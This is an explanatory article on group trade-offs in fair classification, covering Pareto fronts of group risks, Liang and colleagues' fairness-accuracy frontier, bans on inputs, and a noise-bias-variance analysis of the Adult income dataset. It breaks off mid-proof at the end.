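# Pareto-efficient trade-offs between groups in fair classification, and why they can leave groups unequal

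## Group risks and the Pareto front

A classifier is a rule that assigns a person or an object to a category, such as "will repay" or "will default", based on facts such as the entries on a loan application. In machine learning, a computer derives the rule from past cases with known outcomes. Lenders, hospitals and employers use classifiers on people of different sexes, races and ages, and a classifier may make errors much more often for one of these groups than for another. Reducing the errors for one group can increase them for another. Researchers in fair classification therefore study, in part, which of these trade-offs are unavoidable and which a better classifier would remove.

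The main tool for this is Pareto efficiency, a concept from welfare economics named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923). A situation is Pareto efficient when no change could benefit one person without hurting another. Researchers in fair classification replace people with groups and well-being with errors. The Pareto front is then the set of classifiers for which one group's errors cannot be lowered without raising another's.

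These trade-offs arise because a single classifier often has to serve every group. A lender with a separate model for each group could minimise each group's errors independently. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, give two legal reasons why American firms tend not to do this. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lending decisions based on race or sex, and is commonly interpreted as also prohibiting different predictive models for different groups. In hiring, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act discourages group-specific models.

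### Loss and group risk

A loss function measures how bad a prediction is. Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Many classifiers give probabilities rather than a single answer, and two other losses suit them better. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened. If a classifier gives an applicant an 80% chance of repaying and the applicant repays, the Brier score is (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the actual outcome, here −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If the applicant had defaulted, the Brier score would have been 1.28 and the cross-entropy about 1.61. Unlike zero-one loss, both losses are larger when the classifier is more confident in a wrong answer.

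Designers also use substitute losses for a practical reason. Hu and Chen (2020), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, explain that because zero-one loss is not convex (roughly, its graph is not bowl-shaped), designers often train on a convex loss, for which a computer can find the best solution efficiently. A classifier on the front for cross-entropy may not be on the front for error rate, so a claim that a classifier is Pareto-efficient applies only to a particular loss.

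A group risk is the average loss that a classifier causes among the members of one group. For a classifier $h$ and a group $g$,

$$r_g(h) = E\,[\,\ell(h(X), Y) \mid G = g\,],$$

where $X$ stands for the inputs, $Y$ for the true outcome, $\ell$ for the loss and $E$ for the average. The risk vector of a classifier is the list of its group risks, one number per group. A group of a hundred people and a group of a million each contribute one number.

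### Dominance, the front and the equal-risk line

A hypothetical lender can choose among six classifiers for two groups of equal size, A and B. The figures below are invented, and the loss is zero-one, so each group's risk is the percentage of wrong predictions for that group.

| Classifier | Risk, group A | Risk, group B | Overall risk | Risk gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
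| Q | 12 | 24 | 18 | 12 |
| R | 16 | 21 | 18.5 | 5 |
| S | 14 | 27 | 20.5 | 13 |
| T | 20 | 23 | 21.5 | 3 |
| U | 24 | 24 | 24 | 0 |

The feasible set consists of all risk vectors that some available classifier can produce. Here it has six members. In real problems it is usually a region whose extent depends on the inputs and the family of models the designer is willing to consider.

One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good for every group and strictly better for at least one. Q dominates S because its risk is 12 rather than 14 for group A, and 24 rather than 27 for group B. R dominates T. Q, R and T all dominate U. Q and U have the same risk of 24 for group B, but Q has a lower risk for group A. Neither P nor Q dominates the other, since a lender who moves from Q to P makes two fewer errors per hundred for group A and six more for group B. The dominance criterion can't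 be used to decide whether that trade-off is a good one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, economists who relied on the Pareto principle alone had the same problem, because most public policies hurt some people for the benefit of others.

Nothing dominates P, Q or R, and these three make up the Pareto front. On a plot with group A's risk along the bottom and group B's up the side, they form the lower-left edge of the feasible set.

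Some researchers also use a weaker test. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, call a risk vector weakly Pareto optimal if no alternative is strictly better for all groups at once. The difference matters in the following case. Let the lender take R and deliberately spoil its predictions for group A until both groups have a risk of 21. No classifier in the table is strictly better than that for both groups, so the spoiled version passes the weak test. It fails the full one, since R itself is better for A and no worse for B. (Narrowing a gap in this way, by hurting one group without helping any other, is levelling down.)

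The risk gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group risk. The equal-risk line, which is the diagonal on the plot, is the set of points where this gap is zero. U lies on the line, while P, Q and R all lie on the side where group B has the higher risk. Randomising does not help, because a lender who tossed a coin between P and R for each applicant would get the average of the two risk vectors, in which B's risk is still higher than A's. So no efficient choice here gives the groups equal risk, and a lender who insists on equality ends up with U, which is worse than R for both groups.

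A front can lie wholly to one side of the line because some groups' outcomes are harder to predict. Noise, or Bayes error, is the part of a group's risk that no classifier using the given inputs can remove. Suppose that among members of group A with identical applications, 10 in 100 always turn out differently from the rest, and that in group B, 21 in 100 do. Then no classifier can make fewer than 10 errors per 100 applicants in A or 21 in B, however much data the lender collects on the same inputs. Credit records may well have this problem. Fallah and colleagues cite evidence that credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups.

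Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, make the role of noise exact. For the Brier score, the risk of a classifier on the front splits into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

$$r_g(h) = E_g\big[\lVert \delta^Y - p_g(X)\rVert^2\big] + E_g\big[\lVert p_g(X) - h(X)\rVert^2\big].$$

Here $\delta^Y$ has a 1 for the outcome that happened and a 0 for every other, and $p_g(X)$ gives the true outcome probabilities for members of group $g$ with inputs $X$. The first part is the noise. The second measures how far the classifier's predictions are from the best predictions for that group, and only this part depends on the classifier. Cross-entropy splits in the same way. A group's excess risk, or regret, is its risk minus the lowest risk achievable for that group. With the noise levels just given, R has an excess risk of 6 for group A and none for group B.

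Ideally, every group would have its lowest achievable risk at once, which in the example means the pair (10, 21). Martinez and colleagues call this the Utopia point and prove that it is sometimes achievable. If people with the same inputs have the same chance of each outcome whatever their group, one set of predictions is best for every group, and the front shrinks to that point. There is then no trade-off between groups, but their risks may still be unequal, because one group can have more members whose inputs leave the outcome uncertain.

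The minimax classifier is a classifier on the front whose highest group risk is as low as possible. In the table it is R, with a highest risk of 21.

### Two ways to draw the trade-off

Much of the literature considers a different, older trade-off, between overall accuracy and a measure of disparity between groups. In *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, Wei and Niethammer (2020) observe that many training methods minimise "error + λ × unfairness", where λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a unit of fairness. They aim to produce a range of neural networks, from accurate and unfair to fair and inaccurate, so that a regulator can choose one. They also note that a classifier that answers completely at random, at the far end of this range, is perfectly fair by almost all measures.

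A good reason to plot performance against disparity is that the plot shows directly whether a decision maker could have reached the same goal with less inequality, which is one question in a discrimination case. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) uses its own version of the plot, with the decision maker's utility against a fairness score, and connects it to the legal duty to search for "less discriminatory alternatives".

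In the newer framing, each group's risk has its own axis, and neither overall accuracy nor disparity has one. The older framing instead compares classifiers on overall risk and the gap between groups, which are the last two columns of the table. On those two measures, only Q, R, T and U are Pareto-efficient. Yet R dominates both T and U in the newer framing, because moving from R to T to U raises group A's risk from 16 to 20 to 24 and group B's from 21 to 23 to 24. In the older framing, the same moves look like an ordinary trade-off between accuracy and fairness, since overall risk rises from 18.5 to 21.5 to 24 while the gap falls from 5 to 3 to 0.

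P shows the opposite disagreement. It is on the Pareto front of group risks, but Q and R both have lower overall risk and a smaller gap. This second comparison also depends on the sizes of the groups. If group A made up 90% of applicants, the group risks would stay the same, but the overall risk would be 12 for P, 13.2 for Q and 16.5 for R. P would then be the most accurate of the six, while still making 30 errors per hundred applicants in the minority group.

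The problem with T and U comes from measuring fairness by the gap, not from using two axes. Wilms and Heitz also allow other scores, including the utility of the worst-off group. If the highest group risk replaces the gap, R (18.5 overall, 21 for the worst-off group) eliminates T (21.5 and 23) and U (24 and 24). The same holds in general, because a classifier that lowers some group's risk and raises no other group's must lower the overall risk and cannot raise the highest group risk. Someone who cares about the gap for its own sake will still want to keep T and U. The fairness-accuracy frontier that Liang, Lu and Mu (2023) propose in *Algorithm Design* does keep them, because it discards a classifier only when another does better on both groups' risks and on the gap.

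### From equal error rates to group risks

The newer framing grew out of dissatisfaction with equality constraints. The best-known ones come from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). Equalized odds requires a classifier to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. In lending, this means that people who would repay a loan must have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. Hardt and colleagues adjust an existing predictor's decisions, using group membership, to minimize expected loss under the constraint.

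Two groups can have the same false positive and false negative rates but different risks. If a classifier wrongly approves 10% of applicants who would default and wrongly rejects 30% of those who would repay, in both groups, it satisfies equalized odds. But its error rate is 20% in a group where half would repay and 26% in a group where 80% would.

Hardt and colleagues defend the constraint partly on the grounds that it shifts the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to collect better data. That is a serious argument where better data exist. Where they do not, a designer can still satisfy the constraint by predicting worse for the group that the classifier served well. Refusing every applicant also satisfies it, as Hardt and colleagues acknowledge, and only the requirement to minimise loss rules out such solutions.

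Hu and Chen proved that tightening a parity constraint can leave both groups worse off, and they found this effect in the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records used to predict income. However, they measure how well a group does by the share of its members who receive a positive decision, so their result is similar to the one about group risks but does not establish it.

Work on accuracy itself began at about the same time. In *Pareto-Efficient Fairness for Skewed Subgroup Data*, Lees, Balashankar and Subramanian (2019) warned that equality constraints can degrade performance without benefiting any subgroup. In a fuller follow-up paper, *What is Fair?*, Balashankar, Lees and colleagues (2019) gave a medical example. In a study of more than 4,000 emergency patients with possible heart trouble, several symptoms predicted a heart attack in white men, but only sweating did in Black men,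 and no symptom did in white women. A classifier trained on such records might be very accurate for white men and no better than chance for the other two groups. Strict equality would then require lowering its accuracy for white men to chance as well.

Pareto-Efficient Fairness considers only classifiers that are efficient by the weak test. It measures each group's shortfall as $1 - f_g / f_g^{\text{opt}}$, where $f_g$ is the group's accuracy and $f_g^{\text{opt}}$ is its best achievable accuracy, and picks the efficient classifier whose shortfalls vary least between groups. Efficiency alone would not be enough, because a classifier that is best for one group is efficient even if it does badly on the others.

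Balashankar and colleagues illustrate the gain with artificial data and a classifier that compares a single number with a threshold. The best threshold with equal accuracy gives 0.60 for both groups. Another gives 0.71 and 0.63, which is better for both. However, a designer who chose between thresholds at random could achieve equal accuracy above 0.60. A third threshold gives 0.63 and 0.77, and using the second for a random 64% or so of people and the third for the rest would give roughly 0.68 for each group. The loss to both groups therefore comes from insisting on one fixed threshold. In the table of six classifiers, choosing at random among the efficient ones cannot make the groups equal, because every one of them favours group A.

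They also tested the method on the Adult data, with four subgroups by race and gender. An ordinary neural network had subgroup accuracies of 0.890, 0.883, 0.818 and 0.784. A penalty for unequal accuracy brought them closer together but lowered all four, to 0.853, 0.856, 0.806 and 0.778. Pareto-Efficient Fairness raised all four, to 0.935, 0.915, 0.844 and 0.797, but widened the gap between the highest and lowest from about 11 points to about 14. The results illustrate that helping every group and making groups equal are different aims, but the figures deserve some caution. The paper also gives the ordinary network an overall accuracy of 0.630, which is impossible if the four subgroups make up the whole population, since an average cannot be lower than every value in it.

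Martinez and colleagues turned the idea into a general theory a year later. They treat each group's risk as a separate objective, for any number of groups, and use the full test of dominance. A classifier on the front does what they call "no unnecessary harm", because lowering one group's risk would raise another's. They note that earlier discussions of optimality usually concerned the trade-off between error and unfairness, and seldom the trade-off between groups. Their methods for tracing the front and finding the minimax classifier build on this group-based definition.

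Martinez and colleagues' first illustration is a simulated problem with two groups that differ in size and noise level. Its Pareto front never meets the equal-risk line. Along the front, the worse-served group gains as the other loses, up to the minimax point. Beyond that point, the gap closes only because the better-served group does worse. They leave policymakers to choose between the minimax classifier and an equal but more harmful one. They restrict the theory to problems where discrimination has not affected the recorded outcomes, because every risk measures how far predictions are from those outcomes.

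## A test score that is more reliable for one group

The front that Martinez and colleagues simulated never meets the equal-risk line. The same problem occurs in a made-up example small enough to work out by hand. A classifier decides which members of two groups, r and b, a university should admit, and its only input is a pass/fail score on an entrance test. Half of each group would do well if admitted. The score matches the true outcome for 3/4 of group r but only 2/3 of group b. In both groups, wrong passes are as common as wrong fails.

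Liang and colleagues cite a 2004 finding by Rothstein that scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, predict college grades better for high-income students than for low-income ones.

The university has four fixed rules to choose from. With zero-one loss, they have these risks:

| Rule | Risk, group r | Risk, group b |
|---|---|---|
| Admit those who pass | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Admit everyone | 1/2 | 1/2 |
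| Admit no one | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Admit those who fail | 3/4 | 2/3 |

The university can also use lotteries. Suppose it admits a share $s$ of those who pass and a share $t$ of those who fail, and let $k = s - t$, which measures how strongly its decisions depend on the score. Then

$$\text{risk of group } r = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{k}{4}, \qquad \text{risk of group } b = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{k}{6}.$$

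Since $k$ can be anything from −1 to 1, the feasible set is the line segment from (1/4, 1/3) through (1/2, 1/2) to (3/4, 2/3). Raising $k$ lowers both risks, so always following the score dominates every other option, and the front is the single point (1/4, 1/3). The two groups have no conflict over which classifier to use, but group b still gets wrong decisions more often.

The size of the risk gap is $k/12$ when $k$ is positive. It is zero only when $k$ is zero, which means that the university admits the same share of those who fail as of those who pass. The groups therefore have equal risk only if the university ignores the score for everyone. Ignoring it adds 30 wrong decisions for every 120 applicants in group r and 20 for every 120 in group b.

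Equalized odds, the constraint of Hardt and colleagues, has the same effect. Among applicants who would do well, the university admits $3s/4 + t/4$ of group r and $2s/3 + t/3$ of group b, and these shares are equal only if $s = t$. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) compares two signals with the same average noise in a more abstract setting. The first is equally noisy for both groups, while the second is perfect for one group and twice as noisy as the first for the other. Without a fairness constraint, the lowest achievable overall risk is the same for both signals. With the second signal, equalized odds permits only rules that ignore it. Suppose the first signal is wrong for 20% of each group, and the second for none of one group and 40% of the other. If the groups are the same size and half of each has each outcome, equalized odds leaves the lowest overall risk at 20% for the first signal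 but raises it to 50% for the second.

### Reversing the score for group b

Now suppose that the score has the opposite meaning in group b, so that it matches the true outcome for only 1/3 of that group. The score is as informative about group b as before, because a university that dealt only with group b could admit those who fail and still have a risk of 1/3. Nothing changes for group r. But a university that has to use one rule for both groups now faces these risks:

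$$\text{risk of group } r = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{k}{4}, \qquad \text{risk of group } b = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{k}{6}.$$

Any change that helps one group hurts the other, so the Pareto front is the whole segment from (1/4, 2/3) to (3/4, 1/3). It crosses the equal-risk line at (1/2, 1/2).

This front contains a point where the groups have equal risk, but at that point the university's decisions are no better than coin tosses. In the original example, the same point was a mistake because following the score was better for both groups. Here it is Pareto-efficient, and it is also the minimax classifier.

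A complete reversal is artificial, but weaker versions are easy to imagine. A short medical record might be much stronger evidence of good health in a group that sees doctors often than in a group that can't afford to.

The two fronts differ because the same decision affects group b differently in each example. In the original example, admitting rather than rejecting the people who pass lowers group r's risk by 1/4 and group b's by 1/6. With the score reversed for group b, the same switch lowers r's risk by 1/4 but raises b's by 1/6. Real inputs have many more values than pass and fail, and the classifier makes one such choice at each value. Liang and colleagues prove that the feasible set is then a convex polygon, formed by adding up the effects of all these choices. The front has more than one point only if, at some input value, the best decision for group r is the wrong one for group b.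 One can trace the front by starting from group r's best classifier and switching the decisions that are wrong for group b one by one, beginning with those that help group b most for each unit of harm to group r.

### Letting the classifier see the group

If the classifier is also given each applicant's group, it can use a separate rule for each group. Group r's risk can then be anything from 1/4 to 3/4 and group b's anything from 1/3 to 2/3, in any combination. The feasible set is a rectangle, and the front is its lower-left corner, (1/4, 1/3). Reversing the score for group b doesn't change this, because the classifier can reverse its rule for that group.

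Liang and colleagues prove that the Pareto front is a single point when the inputs reveal the group. Each decision then affects the risk of only one group, so the classifier can give both groups their lowest achievable risk at the same time.

They prove that the same thing happens when people with the same inputs have the same chance of each outcome whatever their group. Martinez and colleagues showed that the Utopia point is achievable in this case. At every input value, the decision with the lower expected loss for one group also has the lower expected loss for the other. The original test-score example does not quite fit, because applicants who pass have a 3/4 chance of doing well if they are in group r and a 2/3 chance if they are in group b. But both chances are above one half, so with zero-one loss, admitting is the best decision for both groups, which is enough for the same result.

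Any gap that remains at such a point comes from a difference in noise. A university that sees group identity can close the gap by deciding at random for a third of group r and following the score for everyone else. Group r's risk becomes 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, which equals group b's. This is levelling down, but it raises risk much less than equality without group identity, which raised both risks to 1/2.

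### The fairness-accuracy frontier

By the Pareto standard, nobody should choose equality at (1/3, 1/3) when (1/4, 1/3) is available, but some people would. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Fisman and co-authors in which 31% of subjects chose a more equal division of money even though another division was better for everyone. Liang and colleagues take no position on whether such choices are morally right, but they want a frontier that includes these choices.

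Their fairness-accuracy frontier applies a stricter test before it discards a classifier. One risk vector fairness-accuracy dominates another if it is at least as low on group r's risk, on group b's risk and on the risk gap, and strictly lower on at least one of these. The frontier consists of the feasible risk vectors that nothing dominates in this sense. Anything that passes the Pareto test also passes this one, so the frontier always contains the Pareto front. It may contain more:

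| Inputs | Pareto front | Fairness-accuracy frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Score | (1/4, 1/3) | from (1/4, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2) |
| Score, reversed for group b | from (1/4, 2/3) to (3/4, 1/3) | the same as the Pareto front |
| Score and group identity | (1/4, 1/3) | from (1/4, 1/3) to (1/3, 1/3) |

Whether the two coincide depends on which group has the lower risk under each group's best classifier. A group's best classifier gives it the lowest achievable risk, with ties broken in favour of the other group. Inputs are group-balanced if each group has the lower risk under its own best classifier, or if one classifier is best for both and gives them equal risk. They are group-skewed if the same group has the lower risk under both best classifiers. The reversed score is group-balanced, because group r has the lower risk at its best point, (1/4, 2/3), and group b has the lower risk at its own, (3/4,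 1/3). The original score is skewed towards group r, which has the lower risk at (1/4, 1/3), the best point for both groups.

Liang and colleagues' main theorem is that the fairness-accuracy frontier is the same as the Pareto front when the inputs are balanced, but continues past the end of the Pareto front to the point with the smallest risk gap when they are skewed. Along this extra stretch, the gap shrinks only because predictions get worse, usually for both groups. If the inputs reveal the group, as in the last row of the table, only the better-served group's risk rises.

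The proof is mostly geometric. A point inside the feasible set can't be on the frontier, because there is room to lower both risks by the same small amount without changing the gap, so the frontier must lie on the edge. With balanced inputs, the two groups' best points lie on opposite sides of the equal-risk line. Beyond group r's best point, group b is worse off than group r and its risk is higher than it needs to be. Lowering that risk would help group b and narrow the gap, so these points can't be on the frontier. The same argument rules out points beyond group b's best point, which leaves only the Pareto front between the two.

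When inputs are skewed towards group r, both groups' best points are on the same side of the equal-risk line. Beyond group b's best point, both groups' risks rise, but group r's rises faster, so the gap narrows. Because the feasible set is convex, any other feasible point with as small a gap has a higher risk for at least one group. The points beyond group b's best point therefore stay on the frontier until the gap reaches its minimum.

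In the version that appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in May 2026, with Kyohei Okumura as a fourth author, Liang and colleagues put the practical conclusion in terms of skew alone: making predictions worse for both groups in order to make them fairer is justified if and only if the inputs are skewed. "Justified" here means that somebody who values lower risks and a smaller gap could prefer it, at some rate of exchange. (There is one exception, when the most equal point is already a group's best point. Then the frontier has no extra stretch.)

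Some doctors recommend removing race from clinical prediction tools while acknowledging that it improves predictions for both groups. If the inputs are skewed, these doctors and their opponents may disagree only about how much a smaller gap is worth. If the inputs are balanced, no concern about the gap, however strong, can justify a tool that is worse for both groups, because another classifier would have a gap no larger and lower risks.

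Liang and colleagues also show that every point on the frontier minimises some weighted sum of the two groups' risks and the gap between them. In the original example, with groups of equal size, giving up the score raises the average risk from 7/24 to 12/24 and reduces the gap from 2/24 to zero. That is worthwhile only to someone who gives the gap more than 2.5 times as much weight as average risk. If the university can use group identity, closing the gap raises the average risk only to 8/24, and the gap needs only more than half the weight of average risk. Many more people might accept the second trade-off than the first.

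The answer also depends on what counts as unfair. Liang and colleagues' theorem still holds if the gap is a ratio of risks instead of a difference, although the frontier is then larger. A bigger change is to judge accuracy with one loss and fairness with another. A university might judge accuracy by wrong decisions and fairness by whether it admits the same share of each group. In the original example, half of each group passes, so following the score is perfectly fair by this measure, and accuracy and fairness no longer conflict. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study this more general problem in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. They describe each classifier by the two groups' accuracy risks and the difference between the groups' fairness losses, and derive a testable condition that holds exactly when the fairness-accuracy frontier and the Pareto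 front coincide. Their work extends Liu and Molinari's (2024) *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, which is about estimating the frontier from samples.

### When different noise rules out equality

In all three versions of the example, the noise is 1/4 for group r and 1/3 for group b, but one of the three fronts still reaches the equal-risk line. So a difference in noise alone does not rule out equal risk on the front.

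The definition of balance leads to a simple test. The less noisy group always does better under its own best classifier, because its risk there is lower than any risk the other group can achieve. The only open question is what happens under the noisier group's best classifier. Let group r be the less noisy one, with noise $\nu_r$, and let $\nu_b$ be the noise of group b. Let $x$ be group r's excess risk under group b's best classifier. Group r's risk there is $\nu_r + x$ and group b's is $\nu_b$. The front reaches the equal-risk line exactly when group r does no better than group b at this point, which means

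$$\nu_b - \nu_r \le x.$$

The noise gap must be no larger than the extra risk the less noisy group bears under the other group's best classifier. If the two are equal, the front ends exactly on the line.

The noise gap is 1/12 throughout the example. With the original score, group b's best classifier is also group r's best, so $x$ is zero and the front misses the line. With the reversed score, group b's best classifier gives group r a risk of 3/4, so $x$ is 1/2 and the front crosses the line. When the classifier uses group identity, $x$ is always zero, so the front can reach equality only if the two groups have exactly the same noise.

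The front also misses the line of equal risk under the Brier score, which, unlike zero-one loss, distinguishes a 3/4 chance from a 2/3 chance. With the Brier score, the best prediction for someone who passes is 3/4 in group r and 2/3 in group b, and the front is a short curve from (0.375, 0.458) to (0.389, 0.444). It misses the line because the noise gap is now 5/72 and $x$ is only 1/72. The two groups' risks are equal only when the classifier ignores the score and predicts the same chance for everyone.

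Liang and colleagues give two extreme examples for numerical predictions with squared error. If the relationship between inputs and outcomes differs between groups but the noise is the same, the inputs are balanced. If the relationship is the same but the noise differs, they are skewed. The test for whether inputs are balanced or skewed also covers the cases in between. Suppose a university predicts grades from test scores that have the same distribution in both groups. At every score, group b's average grade is $d$ points higher than group r's. The variance of grades around the average is 4 in group r and 9 in group b, so the noise gap is 5. Group b's best predictions are $d$ points too high for group r, which adds $d^2$ to group r's risk.

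If $d$ is 3, the front reaches equality, since $d^2 = 9$ is more than 5. The university predicts about 2.33 points above group r's average, and both groups have a risk of about 9.44. If $d$ is 2, the front does not reach equality. Group b's best predictions give a risk of 8 for group r and 9 for group b. To make the risks equal, the university would have to predict 2.25 points above group r's average, which is too high for both groups and would raise both risks to about 9.06.

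The test requires each group's lowest achievable risk, not the risk of a model trained on limited data, which also includes bias and variance. For a restricted family of classifiers, such as linear ones, the lowest risk within the family replaces the noise.

Liang and colleagues think it is hard to say in advance whether balanced or skewed inputs are more common. They expect skew where the inputs mean the same thing for both groups but are more accurate for one, as when hospitals keep better records of high-income patients. The credit scores that Fallah and colleagues discuss could be similar. If so, a lender using them probably won't find an efficient classifier with equal risks unless the scores also mean substantially different things in the two groups.

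### Banning group identity or test scores

In the example, equalizing the groups' risks sacrificed much less accuracy when the classifier could use group identity, but American lenders and employers are often barred from using it. Would a regulator who cares about both accuracy and the risk gap want such a ban?

Banning an input can help only when someone other than the regulator chooses the classifier and has different aims from the regulator's. A regulator who chose the classifier would have no reason to ban an input, because a classifier can always ignore it. This remains true when the classifier must satisfy a fairness constraint such as equalized odds. Van Rooyen proves that, even then, adding noise to the data can't lower the best achievable risk.

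In Liang and colleagues' model of this situation, the regulator decides what information the inputs will contain. A university, bank or hospital then chooses the classifier that minimises a weighted sum of the two group risks, ignoring the gap between them. The regulator can allow an input, ban it, make it coarser or add noise to it. In 1997, for example, administrators at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to influence the law school's admissions by giving it applicants' test scores only as intervals.

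With this power, the regulator can bring about any feasible risk vector that the university likes at least as much as having no information. The proof uses an extreme form of coarsening, in which the regulator replaces all the inputs with a recommended decision. The university follows the recommendations as long as doing so is no worse than ignoring them. This is enough to reach every point on the fairness-accuracy frontier in the original example, but not with the reversed score. If the groups are of equal size and the university minimises overall risk, it will never agree to admit those who fail, because that would raise its risk from 1/2 to 13/24. The best the regulator can do for group b is hide the score.

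The first result concerns group identity. If the other inputs are strictly balanced, so that each group does strictly better under its own best classifier, a ban on group identity is bad by the standards of every regulator who prefers lower risks and a smaller gap. Every outcome that the regulator might choose under the ban is worse than some outcome without it. With the reversed score, for instance, the regulator's best outcomes under the ban run from (1/4, 2/3) to (1/2, 1/2). Without the ban they run from (1/4, 1/3) to (1/3, 1/3), and each of the former is worse than one of the latter. If the inputs are skewed, a ban may cost some regulators nothing. In the original example, someone who wants the lowest overall risk, or the lowest risk for the worst-off group, chooses (1/4, 1/3) either way. (This second half of the result assumes that the university prefers each group's best point to having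 no information.)

The regulator can use group identity without showing it to the university. In the original example, it could replace the scores of a random third of group r with coin tosses, without revealing whose. The altered score would match the true outcome for 2/3 of group r, the same as for group b. The university would follow this score, and both groups would have a risk of 1/3. The classifier would not use group identity, but the whole procedure would treat two applicants with the same original score differently because of their group. Liang and colleagues note that this raises the question of how to define unequal treatment when one body controls the inputs and another chooses the classifier.

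Their second result is about other inputs, such as test scores. Every regulator who can use group identity does worse under a ban on test scores, provided that the scores matter enough to decisions. Specifically, the best decision must depend on the score for some members of the worse-served group whose other inputs are identical. If the groups are equally predictable without the scores, this must be true in both groups. Group identity helps because it lets the regulator reveal scores selectively. Before it stopped considering test scores, Berkeley used them partly to find promising applicants from disadvantaged backgrounds who would otherwise have been ineligible.

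When a regulator cannot use group identity, banning a test score can be the best option. Liang and colleagues give an example in which the only input is a score that is always right for group r and right for 60% of group b. Without the score, the risk is 0.5 for both groups. Using it can bring the risks anywhere from there down to 0 for group r and 0.4 for group b, but any use opens a gap, so a regulator who cares only about the gap will ban it. If group identity were available, the same regulator would keep the score and choose a risk of 0.4 for both groups, which is better for both than the ban.

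The University of California has stopped considering standardised test scores, and the US Supreme Court has since ruled against the use of race in college admissions. The UCLA Anderson Review reports the research's conclusion that the end of affirmative action gives some universities more reason to ban test scores. This applies only to universities that would accept worse predictions for both groups to get a smaller gap between them.

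The published abstract states the results on bans differently from the 2023 preprint. According to the abstract, Liang and colleagues find that when inputs are not skewed, banning either group identity or other informative inputs is strictly suboptimal. In the preprint, the result for other inputs instead required that the regulator could use group identity. Taken literally, the abstract's wording is too strong for the reversed score, which is not skewed. A regulator who can't use group identity and wants equal risks above all does no worse by banning the score, since the only equal point is (1/2, 1/2) either way. The preprint's condition excludes this case, because a regulator who could use group identity could reach (1/3, 1/3) with the score.

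Both results also assume that the regulator knows the university's aims and the true distribution of outcomes, and can add exactly the right noise to the inputs. Real regulators often have to choose between fully disclosing an input and banning it. Liang and colleagues warn that their results don't settle that choice, because a regulator may do better by hiding group identity than by fully revealing it, even where a carefully altered version of the data would be better than either.

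## Income prediction for men and women: where the gap comes from

The test-score examples specified exactly how noisy each group's scores were. Real data don't include this information, and a classifier trained on a limited number of records also makes errors that a better one would avoid. When a bank or hospital finds that its classifier makes more errors for one group, the cause may be the inputs, the type of classifier or a shortage of records, and each calls for a different remedy.

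Much of the work on separating these causes uses the Adult dataset, which contains 32,561 records of American adults from the 1994 Current Population Survey. According to *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022), hundreds of research papers have used these records. The task is to use facts such as age, education and marital status to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. About two thirds of the people are men. Around 30% of the men earned more than $50,000, compared with about 10% of the women. Classifiers make more errors for men, so men are the worse-served group when groups are compared by risk.

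### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide each group's risk into noise, bias and variance. For a woman with a particular set of inputs, the best prediction is the more common outcome among women with those inputs, and the noise is the chance that this prediction is wrong. The definitions of bias and variance involve training the same type of classifier many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size. The main prediction is the one that most of these classifiers make for her. The bias is 0 if the main prediction matches the best one and 1 if it doesn't. The variance is the share of classifiers that disagree with the main prediction.

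Averaging over the members of each group gives

$$\text{risk}_g = N_g + B_g + V_g,$$

$$\text{risk gap} = \big|(N_m - N_w) + (B_m - B_w) + (V_m - V_w)\big|,$$

where $N$, $B$ and $V$ stand for noise, bias and variance, and $m$ and $w$ for men and women.

A difference in bias suggests that the type of classifier is too simple for one of the groups. For example, a straight line may fit the relationship between age and income well over the ages common in one group and badly over those common in the other. A difference in variance usually suggests that a flexible classifier was trained on too few records, but the group with the larger variance is not always the one with fewer records. Fallah and colleagues show that when two groups share one linear predictor, the same estimation error can raise one group's risk more than the other's, because the groups' inputs have different distributions. Because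 the predictor is shared, new records from either group can help both.

With squared error, the three parts simply add up. With zero-one loss, Chen and colleagues have to attach weights to two of them. Suppose that the best prediction for a certain kind of person is wrong 20% of the time, and that 10% of the trained classifiers make the other prediction. The average error is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. The bias is 0 and the variance is 0.10, which leaves only 0.16 for noise, although the true noise is 0.20. The weight on noise is smaller than 1 because a classifier that departs from the best prediction is sometimes right by luck. (Variance even counts as negative where the main prediction is wrong, since the dissenting classifiers are then the ones making the best prediction.)

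So the noise term in this version of the formula depends partly on the classifier. A simpler way to do the accounting is to leave noise at its full 0.20 and call the other 0.06 excess risk. In general, if the noise is $\nu$ and a share $q$ of the trained classifiers depart from the best prediction, the average error is

$$(1-q)\,\nu + q\,(1-\nu) = \nu + (1 - 2\nu)\,q.$$

The second term, the excess risk, is never negative because $\nu$ is at most one half. It shrinks as the two outcomes get closer to equally likely.

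### Why equal risk requires extra errors

Chen and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that if two groups differ in noise, no classifier can have a risk gap of zero on average unless it has more bias or variance than the best classifier, or uses additional information. The proof takes a few lines. Write each group's risk as its noise plus its excess risk, and suppose that men have more noise than women. If the two risks are equal, then

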